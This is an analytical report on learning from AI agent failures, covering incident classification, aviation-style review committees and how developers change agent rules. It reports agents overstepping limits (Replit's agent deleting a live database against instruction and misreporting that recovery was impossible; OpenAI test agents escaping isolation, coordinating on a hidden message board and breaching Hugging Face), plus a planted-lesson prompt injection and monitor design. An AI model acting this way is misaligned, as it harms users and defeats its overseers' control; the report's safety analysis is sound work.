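An important weakness of that study is that a committee had reviewed only 2,675 of the 101,239 reports, and Chen and colleagues assumed in the full dataset that none of the others were severe. If the hospital's screeners missed a severe event, a model that also missed it would be scored as correct. An exchange that trains software on its own past decisions would have the same problem.

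This is why reviewers should also read a random sample of the reports that nobody has marked as important. If they read 100 and find nothing serious, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the unmarked reports are serious. But if there are 10,000 unmarked reports, almost 300 could still be serious. A larger sample would help, as would extra checks on the reports that are hardest for software to classify.

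Human reviewers might then read the four urgent reports, the 60 that fit no group and five from each known group, a total of 89 instead of 200. They can also split a group that mixes two causes, and contact a reporter when an account is unclear. Preventing the most common faults may be better than continuing to sort reports about them. Uber's analysts had more credential alerts than they could review, and by the time they saw one, the password had often left the company. Uber therefore added the check that blocks prompts containing credentials, and only six of its 212 detections were wrong.

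### How accurately language models classify reports

Much of this sorting depends on language models putting reports into the right categories. Recent studies suggest that models do this well when the categories are clear but badly when the categories overlap.

In *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*, Krifors, Beskow and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini classify 200 Swedish hospital reports. The model agreed with pharmacists 96% of the time on whether a report described a medication error, but only 76.5% of the time on the type of error, such as prescribing or dispensing. Staff had already filed these reports as medication errors, so the test does not show how many errors the model would find in reports filed under other headings.

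Agreement depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers gave the model examples of past classifications, agreement was only about 50%, because more than 500 people had made them inconsistently. It rose to 75% when the researchers wrote down the pharmacists' unwritten rules. They then added a second prompt that criticised each answer. An exchange would probably gain more from writing down how its best analysts decide than from giving the model thousands of old labels.

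Results on AI incidents are less consistent. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to identify what people had done in response to AI incidents. On 200 records, it was 87% accurate about the actions and 79% accurate about who had taken them. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) used a language model to label Reddit posts about AI harms, and found that 89.2% of its labels on 60 posts were correct. But the two researchers who checked the labels initially agreed on only 71.7% of posts. They were also judging labels the model had already chosen, and it is easy to accept a plausible label you would not have chosen yourself.

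Lambros and Wilson (2026) used a stricter check in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. Three models sorted 6,639 AI incidents, nearly all of them security incidents, into 20 categories or marked them as out of scope. A reviewer classified 1,200 incidents before seeing the models' answers and then made a final decision. Precision, the share of reports placed in a category that belong there, was 93% for prompt injection but only 13% for a narrow class of attacks on the databases that some AI systems search. The models also confused revealing a system's hidden instructions with overriding them, partly because many real attacks do both.

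These models were not the newest, but better ones may not solve the problem. Lambros and Wilson tried four frontier models, and none beat the baseline's balanced accuracy of 0.863. The method did worst on the most relevant test, reproducing only 26% of the existing labels on 46 agent incidents that another group had collected. The sample is small, but an exchange should test any classifier on agent reports before relying on it.

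Grading severity seems harder still. In *Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the reference classification of harm for 75% of complaints. This sounds respectable until one allows for agreement by chance, as Cohen's kappa does:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Claude's kappa was only 0.175, which implies that chance would have produced about 70% agreement. This low kappa strengthens the case for human checks on METR's severity scores.

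An exchange can reduce these errors by having the model classify each report more than once. Krifors and colleagues collected six answers for each report. They suggest accepting a classification when at least five agree and sending the report to a person when the split is 4–2 or 3–3. This catches reports the model classifies inconsistently, but not those it gets wrong the same way every time.

Even good classifiers distort totals, so an exchange should correct its counts. The true number of reports in a category is roughly the number labelled, multiplied by the classifier's precision (the share of those labels that are right) and divided by the share of real cases it finds. For example, if a classifier labels 100 reports as hidden-instruction attacks with 90% precision and finds 60% of all such reports, the true number is about 150.

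### Why reports do not give a failure rate

Even a perfectly sorted set of reports cannot show how often agents fail. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* explains that a count of incidents mixes three things, which can be written as

reports = amount of use × failures per use × share of failures reported

For example, Axios reports that weekly agent requests at Uber grew 9.4 times between February and August 2026. If failure reports had grown fivefold over the same period, failures per request would have fallen by almost half, provided people reported the same share of failures. If they had become half as likely to report a failure, the failure rate would hardly have changed. The framework gives more weight to trends than to totals because a steady reporting bias largely cancels out, but willingness to report may change quickly after a well-publicised incident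 or a new legal promise.

Aviation has the same problem. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%. The pandemic had grounded much of the fleet, so the fall doesn't show that flying became safer. For reasons like this, the FAA advises against using ASRS reports to determine distributions or trends, but considers them very effective for identifying hazards. Reporting systems can also miss most incidents. Krifors and colleagues cite an estimate that hospital systems capture only about 1% of medication errors.

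One database entry may also represent many more events than another. The framework's developers searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of cases rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. A few of the 2025 entries described problems affecting many people, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. Neither the number of entries nor the estimated number of cases measures how much more dangerous the chatbots had become.

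To calculate a rate, someone has to record total use as well as failures. The framework suggests fixing the question in advance by specifying who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which event to count and over what period. For office agents, the question might be "Among invoices that agents using this model version processed, how many led to a payment to the wrong account each month?" Answering it would require deployers to keep:

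- the number of invoices processed and payments attempted, by model version
- the tools and permissions the agent had
- the number of actions that a safeguard blocked
- the share of sessions that a monitor or person checked.

An exchange would need only monthly totals, not the invoices themselves. The NTSB could compare the number of close encounters near Washington National with total traffic because it had a count of flights. Agent software can count its own actions at least as easily.

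Deployers would also have to check a random sample for failures that nobody reported. Suppose a firm's agent makes 50,000 payments, and an auditor checks 3,000 of them and finds three errors. The best estimate is an error rate of 0.1%, or about 50 wrong payments, although with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be between 0.02% and 0.3%. If staff reported only five wrong payments, they probably missed most of the errors.

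Companies may be reluctant to share usage figures with competitors, but an exchange could accept them in broad ranges. Having everyone count the same thing would matter much more. Uber's highest published daily count is 23 times its lowest, so two companies with equally reliable agents could report failure rates that differ by the same factor.

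## Who may change an agent's operating rules

Finding a pattern in the reports is useful only if someone with authority over the relevant rule then changes it. NASA can only alert the people who have that authority. A second aviation programme, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), brings them together to read the reports and decide what to do. AI agents have no established equivalent. Developers, deployers, industry bodies and legislators each control some of an agent's rules, and they rarely meet to discuss a particular failure.

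### How an airline's committee reaches a decision

American Airlines began its version of ASAP in 1994. *Fast Pragmatic Safety Decisions* (Ganter, Dean and Cloer, 2000) describes its weekly meetings in Fort Worth. Pilots had 24 hours to report an event. Three people, one each from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA, then decided what to do about it. Others in the room telephoned for missing facts, explained technical details or brought in witnesses.

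The three often disagreed. The union's representative might think the others were blaming a pilot unfairly, or the FAA's might find a rule clear when the other two found it ambiguous. They settled many of these arguments by looking up the regulation and reading it aloud. Once all three accepted a decision, each tore the report's page out of a binder and added it to a pile for shredding. They also noticed patterns, and someone said "Another one! Another one!" when a report came up about an approach to a particular airport.

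The programme required "unanimous consensus", meaning that everyone had to find a decision acceptable, though not necessarily the best one. Ganter and colleagues thought this arrangement highly effective and saw it as an answer to a weakness in ASRS, where the people best placed to correct a problem may not hear of it in time. However, they studied how one team worked and did not examine whether its decisions prevented accidents.

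Under the FAA's current guidance, *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), an Event Review Committee investigates each report, decides whether to accept it into the programme and agrees on corrective action. Its members are a company manager, an FAA inspector and, usually, a union representative. They exclude reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsification, or reckless or intentional violations. If they cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA inspector decides whether to accept the report.

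The committee has much more power over a pilot than over the airline. It can require a pilot to retrain, and if the pilot does not complete the retraining satisfactorily, the committee excludes the report and refers the event to the FAA. But if the problem lies in the airline's manual or schedule, the committee can only recommend a change. The airline may implement, modify or decline the recommendation, and if it declines, the programme's manager records the reason. Retraining the pilot is therefore the easiest remedy to obtain, even when the problem is in the manual.

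A good investigation can reduce this bias. American Institutes for Research's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees* recommends asking other people who do the same job whether the event was a one-off or whether normal practice differs from the training. It also suggests re-creating the event, in a simulator if possible. If a committee learns that most crews skip the same step, it has good reason to examine the procedure before blaming one crew.

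### What auditors found in 2009

By January 2009, 73 airlines were taking part in the programme. That May, *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009) criticised how the FAA ran its side of it. The report came from the Office of Inspector General, which audits the Department of Transportation, including the FAA.

The audit began after a contract mechanic was killed in El Paso in January 2006 while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within 24 hours, the pilots asked the airline's committee to accept the accident into the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), and it did. The FAA's member of that committee had previously flown for the same airline. When another FAA inspector complained about the decision, the committee member passed the confidential complaint to the airline and the union.

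The NTSB later identified two contributing factors: the airline had not trained contract mechanics sufficiently, and the airport had not publicised its ban on running engines above idle near the terminal. So the rules that most needed attention belonged to the airline and the airport.

The auditors wanted the FAA to exclude accidents from ASAP because the NTSB already investigates them. The FAA replied that staff might be more candid with a committee they trusted, and that a committee could act before the NTSB finished. The auditors answered the point about speed well, noting that NTSB investigators usually arrive within hours and publish preliminary findings. Their answer on candour was less convincing, since they argued only that professionals would understand their duty to be honest with a federal investigator.

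Disputes over discipline for people who reported had also led pilots at American, Comair, Delta and US Airways to leave the programme at some point. Delta's pilots objected to extra flying tests and stayed out from December 2006 until January 2009. At American, the airline and the union could not agree on whether the company could punish a pilot for an event it had learned of without using the pilot's report. Ganter and colleagues had admired American's programme nine years earlier, but good relations in meetings had not been enough to sustain it.

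The auditors also found that quarterly reports repeated the same problems and the same proposed remedies. One airline named missed checklist items as its most serious events in early 2006 and planned to emphasise them in training, but they reappeared in the next two quarters. FAA inspectors forwarded such reports to headquarters without examining why the problem had continued.

Frequent reports can be a sign of trust, so the auditors went too far in taking repeated reports as a sign of an ineffective programme. But proposing the same remedy again without checking whether it worked the first time is hard to defend.

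The information also stayed inside each airline. One airline received 310 reports in a quarter, and the FAA's summary listed three safety improvements but did not describe the other reports. Some of them might have matched reports from other airlines, but the FAA had no central database to check. A newer analysis system covered 13 major airlines and could measure problems the FAA already knew about, but it could not yet identify new trends.

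### What the FAA changed by 2020

The FAA accepted seven of the auditors' eight recommendations and part of the eighth. In 2020 it replaced the circular they had criticised, without following all their advice in the new version.

| Issue in the audit | Position in the 2020 circular |
|---|---|
| Nobody had clearly defined an intentional disregard for safety | Separate definitions of reckless and intentional conduct |
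| Committees could accept accidents | Accidents are still not on the list of exclusions |
| Some inspectors saw reports late | The FAA's member receives reports before the meeting |
| Pilots saw ASAP as an amnesty | The FAA takes no action against an employee over an accepted report |
| Airlines could punish people using other evidence | They still can |
| Remedies did not work, or nobody checked | A yearly review of whether they worked |
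| No national analysis | Quarterly summaries of improvements, with combined figures for inspectors |

The auditors had wanted pilots to understand that the FAA could still send them a warning letter, but the FAA stopped issuing such letters for accepted reports in October 2015 (fourth row). A 2018 law also created a presumption that a voluntary report is valid. Both changes give staff more reason to report, but they also make it more important that the committee is willing to exclude bad cases. The FAA's member may now skip meetings that deal only with less serious reports.

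The committee also uses the yearly review to check whether a later change to a manual, a checklist or training has cancelled out an earlier correction. For example, an airline might add a warning to a checklist in March and lose it in October when someone shortens the checklist. AI companies would do well to make the same check.

### Who controls each layer of an agent's rules

Agents have no single body like an airline's committee, in which the company, the workforce and the regulator can all object. The table shows who can change each layer of an agent's rules, with rough estimates of how quickly they can do so.

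| Layer | Who can change it | Speed | Who can object | How to test it | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Developer | Weeks to months | Developer's staff, and outsiders by commenting | Evaluations before release | Restore an earlier model |
| Written instructions | Deployer, within the developer's limits | Minutes | Staff, informally | Replay past tasks | Restore the old text |
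| Tool permissions | Deployer or owner of the tool | Minutes to days | Teams that need the access | Attempt the forbidden action | Restore access |
| Approval and monitoring | Deployer, and developer on its own service | Hours to weeks | Staff who approve actions | Insert known bad actions | Switch off the check |
| Shared industry controls | Members of the industry body | Months | Members | Common test sets | Withdraw the control, then each member must act |
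| Law | Legislators and regulators | Years | Anyone, through politics or the courts | Limited trials, if any | New legislation or a court ruling |

The layers that are fastest to change are also those where the fewest people can object. One employee can often rewrite a system prompt within hours without asking anyone. Law is at the other extreme, as the EU's postponed duties for high-risk systems show. An industry body such as SAFE would fall in between, since its members could agree on a test within months but each would still have to run it.

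A firm can tighten an agent's permissions without the developer's help, but it may not own the tool the agent uses. If its accounting software offers only "full access" or "no access", the firm cannot remove only the agent's right to delete and has to ask the software company to do it.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic amend their rules

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document, the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group from departments such as research, product, safety and legal approves the final text. Changes usually come from public feedback, problems that staff find in testing, new company policies, or new products and capabilities. A deployer's complaint could therefore start a change, but the deployer would have no vote on it. The company has also run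 pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and suggested rules.

The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Users and deployers can change its defaults but cannot override its hard rules, most of which are prohibitions. When instructions conflict, the model is supposed to follow the one with higher authority, but *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites earlier work which found that models sometimes respond more to a claim of expertise or social authority than to the official ranking.

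Changing the Model Spec does not change a model that is already in use. OpenAI usually writes the document to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and training may take time to catch up. Training can also teach the model something that contradicts the document. OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and fixes it by changing either the model's behaviour or the Model Spec. Changing the document is reasonable when the rule was badly written, but it also lets the company resolve a failure by deciding the behaviour was acceptable. Publishing the Model Spec gives some protection against this, because outsiders can compare the old and new versions.

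OpenAI published a set of test scenarios to check for mismatches, covering as many of the document's statements as possible with a small number of examples. The set is good for finding which areas need work, but it would not show that a model had stopped making one particular mistake. Showing that takes many runs of the same case.

Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lists "several Claude models" among its authors, so the models it governs had some part in writing it. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave, and expects any other training or instruction to be consistent with it. The company publishes the text partly so that people can tell intended behaviour from mistakes and give feedback. Lawfare considers it an open question whether outside reviewers will have any meaningful authority to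 amend the constitution.

Rules this new should probably be easy for the developer to change, since early versions are bound to contain errors. That makes it more important to record each change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined a related set of documents, in which 12 developers describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. It found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification or a log of changes, and that it was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. The median score on the paper's 65 criteria was 18%, and the highest was 34%.

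Those scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may be more careful in practice than its documents show. Still, an airline that rejects a recommendation from its ASAP committee has to explain why in writing, and AI developers could easily do the same.

### Four remedies for a deleted record

Suppose the accounts firm uses the system prompt to tell its office agent to keep all supplier records for ten years. A clerk asks the agent to tidy a folder, and it disobeys this instruction by deleting the records of suppliers the firm no longer uses.

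The firm could respond in four ways:

- write a clearer instruction, such as "Never delete a file in the supplier folder"
- remove the agent's permission to delete files
- make a clerk approve each deletion
- ask the developer to train the model to be more careful with deletions.

This comparison uses invented numbers. In a year, the agent makes 100 correct deletions and 10 wrong ones, and each wrong one costs €400 to fix. Staff time costs €40 an hour. Each change that the firm makes itself costs €100 to set up and test. The new instruction prevents 60% of the wrong deletions. A clerk who checks each request spends one minute on it and catches 80% of the mistakes. If the agent no longer has permission to delete files, staff delete the 100 files themselves, at three minutes each. Retraining prevents 90% of wrong deletions, but the new model takes six months to arrive.

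| Remedy | Wrong deletions in the first year | Cost of those deletions | Cost of the remedy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | €4,000 | €0 | €4,000 |
| Clearer instruction | 4 | €1,600 | €100 | €1,700 |
| Approval by a clerk | 2 | €800 | €173 | €973 |
| No permission to delete | 0 | €0 | €300 | €300 |
| Retraining | 5.5 | €2,200 | €0 to the firm | €2,200 |

Removing the permission takes the least effort here and is also the most reliable option, provided the agent has no other way to destroy a record. If it can still edit files, it could erase a record's contents, so the firm has to check what the remaining permissions allow.

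The ranking changes if the agent's job involves a lot of deletion. With the same 10 mistakes, approval becomes cheaper than removing the permission at about 600 correct deletions a year, and the clearer instruction becomes the cheapest option at about 1,200. The clerk would also become less reliable with that many requests, because people who approve dozens of similar actions tend to stop reading them. If the law required the firm to keep the records and each loss cost €40,000, removing the permission would be worth a great deal of manual work.

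Retraining looks like a poor option for the firm, which cannot order it and would face another half a year of mistakes before it took effect. But it is the only one of the four options that helps anyone else. If 1,000 firms had the same problem, a 90% reduction would save them €3.6 million a year in total. A developer therefore has a much stronger case for retraining than any single customer, provided enough customers report the problem to show that it is common.

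Another, cheaper option, which firms can overlook, is to make the mistake reversible. If the tool moved deleted files to a bin for 90 days, most wrong deletions would take a few minutes to undo instead of costing €400. The Model Spec's guidance on side effects encourages models to prefer reversible actions, but to balance this against finishing the task quickly. A bin built into the tool works however the model balances the two.

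### Replaying the incident

The firm should test its new rule before relying on it. It can start by replaying the request many times in a copy of the folder. If the agent deleted the records in 30 of 100 runs under the old instruction and in none of 100 under the new one, the new instruction would clearly have helped with this request.

The rule may also be too specific. An agent that now leaves the supplier folder alone might still delete customer records, or the same supplier records after someone renames the folder. So the firm should vary the wording of the request, the names and the type of record in its test cases. Ideally, someone other than the rule's author would choose these cases, since the author will tend to think of the ones the rule already covers.

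The firm then checks for new errors. Suppose the agent completes 196 of 200 ordinary tidying jobs under the old instruction but only 180 under the new one, because it now refuses to remove duplicates and empty drafts. At 500 such jobs a year, staff will have to finish about 40 more by hand. At five minutes each, this costs about €133 a year, far less than the new instruction saves. The firm should keep the instruction but might reword it to let the agent remove duplicates.

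A new rule can weaken old ones, so the firm should also replay its earlier incidents. Replaying 50 past incidents 100 times each would take 5,000 runs for every change. At an assumed five cents a run, this would cost €250, which is reasonable for a change to payment rules but excessive for a change to the agent's greeting.

To make reversal easy, the firm should store the old version of the rule with the incident that led to the change and the name of whoever approved it. Without that record, a colleague who finds the new rule inconvenient a year later may remove it without knowing why it was there. It also helps to decide in advance what would justify restoring the old rule, such as the agent failing more than 10% of ordinary jobs. A new model version can undo a correction as easily as an edited checklist can, so the firm should repeat the replays whenever the developer updates the model.

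### Agents that write their own lessons

Some agents now change their own instructions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe a method, ACE, that gives an agent a "playbook" of short lessons, which it reads before each task. The method divides the work among three roles, all of which the same language model can perform:

- the Generator attempts a task and notes which lessons helped or misled it
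- the Reflector examines the attempt and works out what to learn from it
- the Curator turns this into short new entries for the playbook.

Ordinary software then adds the entries to the playbook and removes near-duplicates, without changing the model's weights. Each entry has its own identifier and a count of how often it has helped or done harm, so a person can find and delete bad entries.

On AppWorld, a set of tests in which agents use applications such as email and file storage, an agent based on DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 42.4% on average without a playbook. It scored 59.4% after learning from training tasks with the correct answers available, and 57.2% after learning without them, using only signals such as whether its code had run. ACE needed 75% fewer trial runs than GEPA, an earlier method for improving prompts.

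The separate entries are important. Zhang and colleagues also observed an older method in which the model rewrote all its notes at every step. At one step, the notes shrank from 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words) to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, which was worse than having no notes. If the office agent kept its notes this way, it could lose a lesson about supplier records in a single rewrite.

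*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a way for an agent to improve its method of learning as well as its lessons. It reports training 13.6 times faster than ACE, an earlier method, with 4.8 times fewer trial runs. With faster learning, an agent could amend its instructions many times before anyone reviews them.

### False and planted lessons

These methods depend on feedback about whether a task went well. On a test of labelling financial documents, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7% to 78.3% when it had the correct answers. When the agent had to learn as it worked, without those answers, it filled its playbook with misleading lessons and accuracy fell to 67.3%.

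Office work often provides poor feedback of this kind. When the agent deletes the old supplier records, the folder looks tidy, the clerk is pleased and no error message appears, so the agent might record that deleting inactive suppliers works well. The firm may discover the loss only when an auditor asks for a record two years later, and by then the agent could have applied the lesson hundreds of times.

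An attacker could also plant a lesson by sending a fraudulent email with the sentence "Payments to this supplier no longer need approval" and hoping the agent saves it. An ordinary prompt injection affects the task in which the agent reads it, but a saved one would also affect every later task.

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE with harmful reflections and found that the agent still did better than without a playbook, unless every update was adversarial. This is encouraging about random errors but much less so about fraud, because the test measured average performance across many tasks. A fraudster needs only one false lesson about one bank account, which would hardly change the agent's average score.

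The risk would grow if organisations shared lessons automatically. An exchange that turned reports into rules for thousands of agents could spread a correction within hours, but a convincing false report would spread just as fast. Having a person review each lesson first might add a day, which would do little harm in most cases.

A sensible compromise is to let an agent change its working methods but not its limits. The office agent could note on its own that one supplier puts the invoice number in the footer. Before it could save a lesson about payments, deletions, permissions or approvals, a person would have to review the lesson and the trace it came from, and the lesson would have to pass the same replays as a rule written by staff. The software should enforce this division, because the agent might ignore an instruction not to save such lessons itself.

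### What happens as rules accumulate

If a firm has two incidents a week and adds a rule after each one, it will have about 100 more rules after a year, whether people or agents write them. Recent tests suggest that the agent will follow a smaller share of its rules as the list grows.

*Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) reanalysed nearly 6,000 reports that models had written when given between 10 and 500 instructions about which keywords to use. With 10 instructions, all 24 model configurations followed at least 92% of them. With 500, the best followed 69% and the worst 7%.

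*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models with 10 to 160 rules and used a stricter measure, the share of answers that obeyed every rule. That share also fell as the number of rules grew. Some decline is inevitable on this measure. An agent that followed each rule 99% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all of 10 rules in 90% of tasks but all of 160 rules in only 20%. The keyword tests show that compliance with each individual rule also gets worse.

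Both studies used artificial tasks in which every rule applied at once. In office work, most rules do not apply to most tasks, so the decline may be smaller. But agents also fail to follow many instructions in real projects. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria et al., 2026) compared 2,053 instructions that software developers had written for coding agents with the changes the agents made. The agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time, 8.3% some of the time, and 37.3% never.

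Spot checks can therefore mislead, so each important rule needs its own test. A manager who finds that the agent follows all five rules tested may conclude that it follows the rest, when it could be ignoring a third of them completely. Voria et al. think actual compliance is probably worse than they measured, since most of their checks were lenient.

The firm should also prefer rules that software can check, such as "Never delete a file in this folder", to rules about manner, such as "Be careful with supplier records". *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared an agent's behaviour with its system prompt. The agent, which helps people reflect, followed only the rules that someone could check by counting, such as limits on length, and not the rules about its manner. A stronger warning against being too agreeable may have helped. The share of turns in which the agent validated the user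 fell from 84% to 52%, but the participants had also changed.

These results seem to conflict with ACE, in which long playbooks improved performance, but the two probably measure different things. An agent can score better overall by using the few lessons that suit each task, even if it ignores many others. Ignoring some lessons is acceptable when they are tips about invoice formats, but a rule that the agent must obey every time should not be one entry among hundreds.

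Firms can keep the list of rules short by merging rules that overlap and deleting those that no longer affect test results. They can also enforce the most important rules through technical controls instead of written instructions. For example, an agent without permission to delete files doesn't need an instruction not to delete supplier records.

### Whether the party at fault should write the new rule

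The organisation that caused a failure usually understands it best. The accounts firm knows why it keeps old records and which staff need to delete files, and only the developer can examine how the model was trained. Both can also act quickly, and both will bear the consequences of the change. Charles Billings made a similar argument when he kept ASRS out of decisions about remedies. A rule written by outsiders might look strict but be impossible to follow, and staff would then find ways around it.

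The main objection is that the organisation can choose the explanation most convenient for it. A developer can blame the deployer's prompt, the deployer can blame the clerk, and any of them can add a sentence to the instructions and declare the matter closed. The El Paso case shows that even a committee can have this problem if its supposedly independent member has close ties to the company. An agent that writes its own lessons is an extreme case, because the model that misjudged the task also judges what went wrong.

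The arguments in favour are mostly about who should draft the rule, while the objection is mostly about who should approve it and check that it works, so it makes sense to separate these jobs. The organisation at fault could propose the change, someone with different interests could object, and a third person could run the replays. ASAP does the first two fairly well, but the audit suggests it did the third badly.

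The accounts firm does not need a formal committee for this. The manager who runs the agent could draft the rule, the clerks who use the agent could say what the rule would prevent them from doing, and a colleague who did not write the rule could test it. For a small change, this might take an hour. The developer is harder to include, because one mid-sized customer cannot make it attend a meeting or explain why it will not retrain a model. Suppliers have even less say, although the agent may delete their records.

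## What changed after five agent failures

In all five cases, the company whose agent failed also wrote the first new rules. Replit's and Amazon's coding agents were doing ordinary work, while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing theirs. Replit learned of its failure within days because a customer complained in public. Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest breach, and began looking only after a competitor disclosed something similar.

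### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs software from a customer's written requests. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

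Lemkin noticed the loss himself, so nobody had to notify him. He described it on social media, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied within days. Masad called the deletion unacceptable, promised a refund and said the company would investigate.

Replit began to separate its customers' development databases from their live ones, so that an agent working on new code would not touch real records. It also worked on a mode in which the agent can discuss a plan without changing anything, and on making projects easier to restore. These were good choices, because Lemkin's instruction had failed and Replit replaced it with a restriction on what the agent could reach. A reliable way to restore data also limits the damage from mistakes nobody has anticipated.

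Replit chose these changes itself, and no outside body appears to have checked them. It probably responded quickly partly because Lemkin had a large following. An accounting firm with the same complaint would more likely have dealt with customer support, and Replit might not have changed its product until several such firms had complained.

### Amazon's outage and the dispute over its cause

In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending went down for 13 hours in one region of mainland China. In February 2026, the Financial Times, citing unnamed Amazon employees, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change the system, and that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

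Amazon disputed this account. It blamed user error, not AI, because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. It also said that Kiro asks for approval by default and that no customer had contacted the company about the interruption. Amazon denied the newspaper's report of a second outage linked to its AI tools.

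The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. Amazon is right that an agent without permission to delete the environment could not have deleted it. But an engineer with the same permissions might well have tried something less drastic first. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the permissions were a contextual factor and the choice to delete was an error in decision-making. A good incident report would record both. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to emphasise the permissions. Without the trace, outsiders can't judge how much the agent's choice mattered.

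Amazon changed its rules to require a second person to review access to live systems, which would help whichever explanation of the outage is right. Amazon made this decision itself, without any known outside check. The tool's customers could see that it was down, but they learned of the agent's possible role from a newspaper about two months later.

### The warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

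Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied credentials, private data and source code. The agents were taking a test of how well they could exploit security flaws, and they should have had no internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

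The technical report that OpenAI published on August 26 describes several earlier warnings:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for each other, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security monitor raised an alert about agents in the same type of test. Responders found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
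- On July 5, after the agents' activity had brought down an internal server, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having missed the signs and failed to act on them, which is a little harsh on the staff who responded on July 5. They took the server offline, closed the flaws they had found and reported one of them to the software's maker. But they treated the event as a server problem. When the tests resumed on July 7, the agents were just as inclined to look for a way out, and they found another one the next day.

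OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. The evidence was split among several offices, as it was before the crash of Flight 514, but in OpenAI's case the offices all belonged to one company.

### How Hugging Face found out

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said its own AI was integral to detecting and investigating the attack. The company disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

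OpenAI discovered partly by luck that it was the attacker. On July 19 its security monitor raised an alert because agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, and about five and a half hours later staff began to stop the tests. While investigating, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20, the day it made the connection, and announced the incident on July 21. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken much longer to find out.

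Hugging Face therefore learned the source of the intrusion nine days after it began, but less than a day after OpenAI did. A legal deadline for notification would have made no difference, because such deadlines usually start when the company discovers the incident. Stopping the run on June 27 might have prevented the attack.

### The rules that OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the test from its systems and, on July 25, stopped all training and use of the research model. On August 18, it announced that it had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Axios reported that month that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

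The most useful new rule covers what staff do after an alert. OpenAI is extending the automated monitors that read its agents' reasoning and actions, and it wants them to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the people on call cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff would therefore need a good reason to let a run like the one on June 27 continue, which it did because nobody thought it necessary to stop it.

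An hour is probably fast enough for an attack like the one in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to go from a single machine at Hugging Face to controlling several clusters, but faster agents would leave less time. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

Other changes restrict what test agents can reach. High-risk agents must run on isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so a single flaw should no longer let them out. OpenAI is also adding safety training and defining severity levels that determine who responds and who may pause a model, isolate a system or notify outsiders. These response rules may matter as much as the technical ones, because some people who could have understood the warnings in June and July didn't see them.

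OpenAI lists many of these measures under the heading "Changes made", but some are still plans. For instance, the tool for shutting down tests across the company was still in development. It is also hard to assess OpenAI's claim that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, because the company made it after learning exactly how the agents had behaved. A monitor that recognises one known attack may still miss a different one.

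OpenAI's leaders decided on the changes, and an internal group of safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board reviewed them. Hugging Face helped OpenAI reconstruct what had happened, but OpenAI's report does not describe Hugging Face as having any say over the new rules.

### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning text.

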